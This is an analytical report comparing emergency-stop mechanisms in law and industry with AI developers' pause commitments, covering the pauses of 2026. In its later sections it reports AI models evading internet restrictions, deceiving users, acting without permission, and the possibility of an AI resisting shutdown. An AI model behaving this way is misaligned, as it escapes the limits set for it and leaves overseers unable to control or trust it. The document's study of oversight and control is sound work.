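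The Act requires an inquiry after every use. The Public Order Emergency Commission, which carried out this one, concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the very high legal standard for using the Act. But civil liberties groups had also challenged the decision in court, and in January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court found it unreasonable and held that some of the measures had breached constitutional rights. Three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026. The judges accepted that the protests were disturbing and disruptive but thought they "fell well short of a threat to national security," according to Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026).

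The government argues that both courts judged its decision with the benefit of hindsight. However, CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the appeal judges considered the record the government had when it made the decision. Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal* reports that on October 22, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the case, along with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups. The lower courts' rulings stand in the meantime.

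It is hard to say how well this design has worked. The emergency was short, and the government had to explain itself in public within a year because an inquiry was compulsory. But it is still unclear what the Act permits. The inquiry approved the Act's only use, two courts ruled against that use, and a third has yet to rule. A future cabinet might respond by preparing a better case for using the Act, or it might look for another law, as British ministers did.

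### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, proposed a different way to limit emergencies in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two after an attack, since the legislature might need that long to meet and consider the facts. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. Extending it for another two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the two months after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. Voigt calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator". South Africa's constitution has a version with fewer steps, in which a simple majority can approve the first extension but later ones require 60 percent.

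Ackerman's proposal makes emergency powers easy to obtain but steadily harder to keep. An American president with the support of 34 of the 100 senators can sustain a veto and so keep an emergency going indefinitely, whereas 21 senators could end one at the top of Ackerman's escalator. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to hold the majority on the committees overseeing an emergency, so that legislators would not have to rely on the executive's account when they voted.

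The same feature could end an emergency too early. A pandemic can last two years, and under Ackerman's rule a fifth of the legislature could then block measures that everyone else thought necessary, or demand unrelated concessions for its votes. Ackerman answers that the legislature can pass ordinary laws for a problem that lasts this long. But ordinary laws don't lapse when the emergency ends, and Voigt warns that governments that rely on them in emergencies may restrict civil liberties permanently.

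The escalator also depends on who can change it. Viktor Orbán's coalition in Hungary had two-thirds of the seats, enough to pass the 60 percent stage but not the 70 percent stage. However, two-thirds was also enough to amend the constitution, so the coalition could have removed the rule. If the US Congress created the escalator by statute, it could also repeal it by statute.

### Do legal limits hold in an emergency?

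Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, doubt that any such design would work. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that legislators can't foresee the next crisis and so write vague laws with generous exceptions. When the crisis comes, legislators know less than the executive and act more slowly, so they usually grant it whatever it asks for. Judges have the same disadvantages and don't want the blame for a disaster, so they defer or wait until the danger has passed. Posner and Vermeule cite the National Emergencies Act as a law that failed to constrain presidents. They think elections and public opinion do restrain presidents, because a president who loses the public's trust can't get much done.

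History gives them some support. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) says that "reflexive deference has been the norm" among common law courts reviewing emergencies. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), Britain's highest court refused to examine whether the Home Secretary had good reason to detain a man without trial, though lawyers now admire Lord Atkin's dissent.

The wider record is less favourable to their view. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. This low share doesn't prove that limits work, because governments can easily obey a constitution that permits nearly everything. But if governments broke the rules because the rules were too tight, unlawful emergencies should be more common where the constitution lists few grounds for declaring one. Among 97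 emergencies over domestic events, they were less common there. Peltz, too, found less abuse where a country had an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

The rulings in Canada and the United States show that judges will sometimes overrule the executive on what it calls an emergency. Posner and Vermeule could reply that the Canadian courts ruled long after the protests had ended and that the American tariffs stayed in force during the litigation. The reply has some force, since a later ruling can't undo the days a protester spent unable to use a bank account. But Trump lost the power to impose tariffs under IEEPA while he was in office and still wanted to use it.

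Law and public opinion also depend on each other more than Posner and Vermeule suggest. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff delayed the soldiers, and some of the security forces hesitated. This gave 190 legislators time to vote against martial law. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of legislators demands it, and Yoon did so within hours. The legislators might never have voted without the crowds and staff, but their vote was binding only because of the constitutional rule. Canada's compulsory inquiry likewise gave voters information they could use to judge the government.

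The cases suggest that loose powers become routine and that ministers may bypass very strict ones. An American president can renew an emergency so easily that renewal is the normal outcome. Britain's 2004 Act sets such strict tests that ministers used an older law with weaker safeguards instead. Three statutes from rich common law countries can't show how often either happens, and ministers might have avoided the 2004 Act even if its tests had been milder. But the British case does point to a problem with making a power available only when no other law will do. Ministers then have to look for another law, and the one they find may give Parliament less control.

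## What happened in industries where someone can order a stop?

States of emergency are hard to compare because each has its own politics. Food companies, stock exchanges, banks and oil rigs face smaller emergencies more often, and all have rules about who may halt what. American food regulators can order a recall if a company refuses to do one. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, and bank supervisors must step in when a bank's capital drops below fixed levels. On an offshore rig, any worker may stop a dangerous job.

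### Food recalls: one order in fifteen years

Until 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food, could order recalls of infant formula but could only request recalls of other foods. The Food Safety Modernization Act gave it the power to order those too, and FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority, FY 2024* describes the process. The agency must first find a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated or mislabelled and will cause serious illness or death. It must then give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company doesn't, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately, and must offer an informal hearing within two days. Only after that can the FDA order a recall.

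The FDA has issued one such order, in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response to a Raw Dairy* (2026). Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021) counted three uses, probably because it included cases in which the agency only began the process. By comparison, companies reported 1,557 food recalls between October 2012 and May 2015, or about 600 a year.

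The high rate of voluntary recalls is weak evidence that the FDA's new power works. Supporters of the "benign big gun" could read these numbers as a success, since a credible threat should rarely need to be carried out, but *Food Safety* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that companies usually recalled dangerous food voluntarily even before the FDA could order them to. They had other reasons to cooperate, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and the risk that the FDA would ask a court to seize the food.

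The power might still have made reluctant companies act faster. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process Did Not Always Ensure* (2017) examined 30 voluntary recalls from the years after the law passed. Companies took a median of 29 days, and an average of 57, to begin a recall after the FDA learned of a possible hazard. The auditors chose complex cases, partly because of signs of delay, so these figures don't describe a typical recall, but they do show that some companies were slow to act. One maker of dietary supplements waited 303 days after a warning letter to recall its product, and gave away free samples of it for more than eight months of that time.

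The auditors also found a reason such companies might not have felt threatened. Under its own procedures, the FDA had to finish a scientific evaluation of the hazard before it could start the mandatory process. Fourteen of the 30 recalls needed a new evaluation, and in 12 of them the company began its recall before the FDA had finished, when the agency couldn't yet order one. In those 12 cases, the FDA finished its evaluation a median of 111 days after it first learned of the possible hazard.

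The companies caused some of this delay, because they held much of the evidence and didn't always hand it over promptly. In one case, 161 days passed before a company agreed to recall nut butter contaminated with salmonella, and at least 14 people fell ill. FDA staff also disagreed about whether "reasonable probability" required "water tight" proof. GAO's *Food Safety* (2012) had already criticised the agency for not documenting how it would weigh evidence before ordering a recall.

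Formally threatening to use a recall power seems to work better than just having it. In 2013 the FDA sent a supplement maker, USPlabs, the letter that opens the mandatory recall process, and the company began a recall three days later. This is only one case, though, and the company had already held out for weeks. The 2018 order concerned powdered kratom, a plant product, that was contaminated with salmonella. HBW Insight's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018) reports that the FDA wrote to the manufacturer on March 30 and 31, and ordered the recall on April 2 after the company's staff refused to discuss the findings. So the process can take only days once the agency has evidence and decides to act.

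In 2026 the FDA decided not to order a recall during an outbreak of *E. coli* that investigators linked to Raw Farm, a Californian producer of unpasteurised milk and cheese. Nine people fell ill, mostly children under five. The company refused to recall its cheddar for several weeks and then did so "under protest" on April 2. Henderson (2026), in *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends*, reports that the FDA gave no reason for its decision, and that members of Congress asked whether the company's relationship with the health secretary had influenced the agency. The FDA also had grounds to hesitate, because although seven of the eight patients whom investigators interviewed had consumed the brand, the one cheese sample that tested positive matched a different outbreak. Because the FDA had no duty to explain itself, outsiders can't tell whether it doubted the evidence or was doing the company a favour.

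The FDA often has the milder option of warning the public directly. It did so in May 2026, after a confectioner told only one of its customers to remove products with undeclared nuts and milk (Food Safety News, *FDA issues warning after cookie company refuses to recall products*, 2026). But a mistaken warning can also be costly. In 2008 the FDA advised consumers to avoid certain tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak that it later traced to peppers. A tomato industry representative put growers' and shippers' losses at $145 million. GAO looked for schemes that had compensated food producers after such an error and found none.

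### Trading halts and the rush towards a threshold

American stock exchanges halt trading by a fixed rule, so nobody has to decide whether to stop. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all trading in shares halts for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The exchanges adopted the first version of these *circuit breakers* after the crash of October 1987, to give traders time to find out what was happening and to arrange money for their purchases.

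The 7 percent rule took effect in 2013 and first halted the market on March 9, 2020, as the pandemic spread. It halted the market again on March 12, 16 and 18. Prices fell further after some of these halts, and the index closed 12 percent down on March 16, but it never reached the 13 percent level. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without it.

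China's experience was much worse. From January 2016, a move of 5 percent in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent in the early afternoon, then reached 7 percent within a few minutes of trading resuming. On January 7, the market hit the first threshold within about 15 minutes of opening and closed for the day about two minutes after it reopened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

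A known threshold for halting trading can draw prices towards it, which economists call the *magnet effect*. Suppose an investor plans to sell shares this afternoon, and the index is one percentage point from the level that closes the market. If she waits, she may be unable to sell until tomorrow, at a price she can't predict, so she sells now. Other investors reason the same way, and their sales push the index towards the threshold. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a formal version of this argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), in which a halt can make prices more volatile by causing traders to trade earlier.

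*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, reaches a similar result in a different way. In their model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy shares from pessimistic ones. This is safe only while they can sell quickly, so they have to cut their borrowing before a halt. The pessimists then set the price, which falls. As the index approaches the threshold, traders anticipate this drop, and volatility rises sharply. A halt can still make investors better off on balance if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

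Evidence from real markets is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which capped how far each share price could move in a day. Prices accelerated towards the upper limit as they neared it, but the study found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit, where a panic would matter most. The Chinese halts look like a clear example of this effect, but the currency was also weakening that week and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, which gave investors other reasons to sell. Shares continued to fall through January after the rule was removed.

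The spacing of the thresholds probably helps explain why the two countries fared so differently. After the first halt, Chinese traders would lose access to the market for the day if prices fell another two percentage points. American traders would face another halt only if prices fell six more points, and it would again last only 15 minutes. A series of increasingly strict measures can make a panic worse if the steps are close together and the last is much harsher than the first.

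### Banks: a duty to act, on a late signal

In the 1980s American supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the delay increased the cost to taxpayers. Congress responded in 1991 by taking away some of the supervisors' discretion. Under *prompt corrective action*, a bank's capital determines what its supervisor must do. Capital is what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurance fund do. The table gives two of the ratios that place a bank in each category.

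| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some deposits that brokers arrange |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
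| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The supervisor must go further, for example by requiring the bank to sell shares or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | No separate level | Tangible equity of 2% or less | The supervisor must close the bank or take control of it within 90 days, unless it documents a better course |

Closing a bank while its tangible equity still equals about 2 percent of its total assets should leave no loss for the insurance fund. The 2008 financial crisis tested this. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through the process for low capital and then failed had caused a loss to the fund. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never been through the process. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the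 rule achieved nothing. GAO credited the process with encouraging some banks to raise capital and with making closures more orderly.

The main weakness was the trigger, because capital falls late. A bank carries a troubled loan at close to its full value until it recognises a loss, and the bank itself makes the first estimate of that loss. By the time capital falls, there have often already been signs of trouble, such as poor earnings, risky concentrations of lending and bad examination results. A supervisor whose duty to act begins when capital reaches 8 percent may be too late to save the bank. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers based on earlier signs.

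A capital trigger can also miss a failure entirely, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. At the end of 2022 the bank had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and accounting rules allowed it to leave these losses out of its capital. It was still officially well capitalised on March 9, when customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. Supervisors had discretion to act earlier on other grounds. A mandatory trigger guarantees a minimum response, but supervisors may come to see no need to worry until it is reached.

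### Offshore rigs: anyone may stop the job

Since 2013 US rules have required offshore oil and gas operators to give everyone on a rig *stop-work authority*, which lets them halt or refuse a job if there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Only one designated person on the facility can decide that the danger is over, and they must record the decision to resume work in writing. Workers must be able to use the authority "without fear of reprisal."

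Regulators wrote this rule after the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion of April 2010, which killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. But companies already had similar policies, and workers on the *Deepwater Horizon* were allowed to order a stop. A few weeks before the explosion, the rig's owner, Transocean, commissioned a survey of its crews. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the national commission's report on the disaster, 46 percent of the crew members surveyed on the rig felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

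Fear was probably only part of the explanation. On the day of the explosion, the crew tested whether the cement had sealed the well and found pressure where there should have been none. The people in charge discussed the reading, accepted a mistaken explanation for it and carried on. A right to stop dangerous work does little good when people believe the work is safe. Anyone who doubted the explanation would also have had to overrule more experienced colleagues on a project already late and over budget.

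There is much less evidence about how often workers use the authority today. The rule requires operators to document the decision to resume work, but not to send the regulator a count of stops, and crews settle many small hazards by talking to each other. A low count would be hard to interpret anyway, because it could mean that a rig is safe or that its workers are afraid to stop work. The title of a 2018 paper by Weber and colleagues in *Safety Science*, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, describes the pressure to get work done, which exists even where no manager would punish anyone for stopping.

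Someone also has to enforce the promise of no reprisals. The national commission recommended that Congress give offshore workers the same whistleblower protection as workers in comparable industries. Without it, a worker who loses his job after stopping a drill may have no clear legal remedy, even if company policy forbids reprisals. Many rig workers work for contractors, so an operator can also retaliate by no longer requesting a particular person, without formally dismissing anyone.

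### How far the comparison with AI goes

A trading halt is hard to dispute but easy to anticipate because everyone can see the stock index that triggers it. Food companies and banks can easily delay a stop because they control much of the evidence about their own condition. AI developers are more like food companies and banks, since they run many of the tests for dangerous capabilities on their own machines. If an official needs proof before ordering a stop, the least cooperative developer may gain the most time. A stop power would work better if it came with access to test results and logs, and if officials could impose a temporary restriction when a developer refused to provide them.

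The expectation of a stop could also cause a rush in AI. A developer that expects its next test to block a release could bring the release forward, and customers who expect a shutdown could all try to extract their data or finish their work at once. This is an inference from the behaviour of traders, who can sell in seconds, and the effect might be much weaker for companies that plan months ahead.

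The Raw Farm case suggests that any discretionary power could easily be improved by requiring its holder to record reasons for not using it. An automatic rule avoids suspicions of favouritism, but AI has no measure of danger as reliable as a share price. A 7 percent fall in a share index can be measured exactly, while a model that exceeds a danger threshold in a test may be harmless in use, and one that stays below it may be dangerous. Even measures of bank capital, which accountants have refined for decades, gave poor warning.

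Stop-work authority is hard to transfer from oil rigs to AI developers. A driller who stops a lift because a cable is fraying can show colleagues the cable. An engineer who wants to stop a training run may have only an odd test result and a theory about what it implies, and the harm could be months away and far from the office. She is more likely to be wrong, or at least unable to prove she was right, so she would need stronger protection than a rig worker.

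These industries differ from AI most in what is left after a stop. A halted market reopens with the same shares in it. GAO estimated that companies recovered only about 36 percent of the food in the FDA-supervised recalls of 2003, but food that a recall misses eventually spoils or gets eaten. Stolen model weights don't spoil, and whoever has them can make more copies. A sufficiently capable AI system might also try to prevent its own shutdown. The industries with the best records of stopping things have had little need to plan for either problem.

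## What have AI developers promised to stop for, and have the promises held?

Most promises by AI developers to stop are *if-then commitments*, under which a company must halt if a model shows a specified dangerous capability and the specified safeguards aren't in place. For example, if a model could guide someone with a basic science degree through making a biological weapon, the company would have to block such requests and guard the weights against theft before releasing the model. Capital ratios impose a similar duty on bank supervisors, but an AI company chooses its own threshold, measures the model against it and can rewrite it.

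People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on such a commitment, because it requires little of developers until a model gets near the threshold. The prospect of a halt also gives staff a reason to build the safeguards early. Anthropic (2026) calls this effect an "internal forcing function" in explaining the latest rewrite of its policy.

### From a charter clause to company frameworks

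OpenAI made an early promise to stop in its 2018 Charter. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such a system first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would itself judge the project's values and chances, and there is no public sign that it has ever applied the clause.

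Anthropic published the first full framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards that models above a certain capability would need. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's.

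At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including these three, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. OpenAI reaffirmed its summit commitments in *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). The Seoul text makes no exception for competitors' actions, but each company sets its own thresholds.

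### What the current texts require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, imposes a duty to delay only for "highly capable" models. To apply that label, Anthropic would have to conclude that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets Critical thresholds in three areas. A model reaches the cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels so that the company has time to respond.

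| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and either it has a clear lead or every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | A model reaches a Critical threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A model reaches an alert threshold, and the available safeguards may not be enough |
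| Is a stop required? | Yes in those two situations, if its own safety case or safeguards fall short; otherwise optional | Yes, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard | General release requires an approved safety case; a halt to development is optional |
| Exception for competitors | Part of the trigger, and the first duty ends if Anthropic loses its lead | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones | Google DeepMind may follow the framework only if other developers adopt similar measures |

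Neither of Anthropic's two duties requires it to delay if two rivals are about to match its best model and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not every competitor has strong safety measures. The company considers this case likely enough to prepare for, and promises to explain publicly why it is going ahead. Its board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve the explanation. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its duties don't cover, which leaves the decision to the company.

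OpenAI's duty is broader, but the clause only requires the company to have "specified" a standard for its safeguards. Read alone, it would let OpenAI resume work before meeting that standard. Another part of the framework partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether the safeguards do so.

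Before OpenAI uses its exception for competitors, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Even so, OpenAI could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

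Anthropic used to describe its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model above a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned a stricter standard, meant to stop states from stealing model weights, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

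Anthropic's main reason was that other companies might not stop. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought that no single company could put in place some of the safeguards it would eventually need, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

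Anthropic had also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such studies finish. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

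In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. The 2023 version already let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the policy had read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have stated the condition directly. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression.

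Williams and Freund also regret losing the signal that a pause would have sent. If Anthropic had halted its business, governments would have had strong evidence that it took the danger seriously. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release is unlikely to have the same effect, and Anthropic mostly writes and judges such reports itself. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But Williams and Freund had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they came to think that admitting the limits of a promise is better than leaving in place one that nobody would follow.

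A promise can be useful even if the company would eventually break it. Anthropic reports that its policy pushed it to develop filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. The company is judging its own policy here, but it had little reason to give credit to a commitment it was about to weaken. If-then commitments seem to have worked where the safeguards were not too burdensome.

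The timing of the rewrite supports a less generous reading. In a policy update of February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not reached a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Reaching the old threshold wouldn't in itself have required a pause, but Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of its models pursuing their own goals. Kydland and Prescott's theory of time inconsistency predicts this pattern, in which a promise becomes less attractive as the time to keep it approaches. But a company that learned in good faith that its threshold was badly drawn would behave in much the same way.

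### The stops of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026. Some of the stops affected *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The dates come from the companies' own disclosures, and no outside body is known to have verified when any of the stops began or ended.

| Stop | Date and length | Scope | Restart condition | Cause |
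|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Disclosed July 20, after limited access had resumed | Internal use of a model trained for long tasks | New tests, better alignment, closer monitoring and more control for users | Failures that earlier tests had missed; discretion |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks, disclosed August 18; its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | More secure research environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, evidence from smaller ones | The Hugging Face break-in and the cyber capabilities of a new model; discretion, close to a written trigger |
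| Anthropic's pause | Several weeks, disclosed August 31 | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Unclear | Apparently discretion, since its policy has no cyber threshold |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days, ending October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Additional safeguards; training resumed without internet access | A model in training got around its internet restrictions; discretion |
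| GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported September 28; still held back on November 18 | A public release planned for October | None announced for this version | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests; discretion |

OpenAI came closest to applying a written stop clause in August 2026. It announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week training pause. Many Astra jobs were still on hold, but training and evaluations that met the new requirements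 had continued.

This wasn't a halt to development in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could reply that it had only failed to rule out the Critical threshold, and that its new requirements specified what a Critical model needed. It declared Astra a Critical model on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some outside experts thought the duty to halt had arisen earlier, because the models behind the Hugging Face break-in might already have passed the Critical threshold. Since OpenAI interprets its own framework, nobody outside the company could settle the question.

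The framework was also out of date when OpenAI needed it. In April 2025 the company said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still in progress on August 18. Both leading companies changed their rules, or began to, as their models approached an important threshold.

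Most of the other stops were prompted by a model's behavior, which the written triggers hardly cover. OpenAI explains in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence helps a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The September pause began after a model in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to query an outside chatbot. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't always honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

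OpenAI's halt clause depends on what a model can do. Under its framework, a model's tendency to undermine safeguards is a subject for research and may call for stronger safeguards, but it doesn't trigger a halt. So the companies stopped several times when their policies didn't clearly require it. This counts in their favour, but they were also free to continue, and they chose when to resume. OpenAI may also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for commercial reasons. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users.

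OpenAI introduced a firmer rule in August. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### Where the promises stand in December 2026

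OpenAI has resumed training its most capable models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the September pause lasted 11 days, and the Russian outlet The Insider reported in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that training resumed on October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI says it trains frontier models without live internet access. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers.

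Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI also requires an approved safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This shifts the burden of proof, because work can't begin until someone has approved the case for it. But the reviews are internal, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* at least begins to cover model misbehaviour in writing, with a risk tier for loss of control.

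The latest published version of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be the April 2025 text, and the latest version of Anthropic's policy appears to be 3.4. Anthropic hasn't announced a model that meets its definition of "highly capable", so its duties to delay haven't been tested yet.

### Would one company stop while its rivals carried on?

OpenAI paused alone in August, though many people doubt that any company would, because its rivals would take its customers and staff. Anthropic had given a version of this argument a few months earlier for dropping its pause commitment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position that week, which was that its most capable models didn't require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI then shelved a model in September, when, in Mowshowitz's view,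 Anthropic had a clear edge.

The doubt is more plausible for long pauses. OpenAI's training pauses lasted about two weeks, and a company can make up that much time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Nobody yet knows whether a company would wait six months for a safeguard while a competitor released two new models.

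Suppose two AI companies each value the safety gained from one company's pause at 3 units. Pausing sets a company back 2 units if its rival pauses too, and 5 if the rival carries on. A company that pauses alone ends up 2 units worse off (3 − 5), but if both pause, each ends up 4 units better off (3 + 3 − 2). Neither would promise to pause regardless of what the other does, but both would like a joint pause.

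Whether a joint pause would last depends on how much a company could gain by breaking it. A company that broke the pause would still get the 3 units of safety from its rival's pause. If taking the rival's customers were worth less than 1 unit, the company would do better to keep pausing, and would need only proof that the rival had stopped. If those customers were worth more, both companies would be tempted to cheat, and the pause would also need penalties.

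In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for joint pauses. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant research and notify the other developers, who would pause similar work. They would then study the danger together and resume only once they had adequate safeguards. In the weakest version, companies would take part voluntarily under public pressure. Alternatively, they could sign a contract or all hire the same auditor and give it the power to require a pause, or a government could make the scheme law.

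Alaga and Schuett see antitrust law as a serious obstacle. Competition law in the United States and Europe restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models could look like one. The concern is reasonable, because leading companies might use safety as a pretext for a pause that holds back a smaller rival, or share commercial plans while discussing risks. Companies could reduce the danger by tying each pause to a failed test and letting an independent auditor handle the information. A legal requirement would be safer still, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything with each other.

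In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did. If the evaluators had access to training records and could publish their findings, they could provide the proof that this year's pauses lacked, but they couldn't make a company stop.

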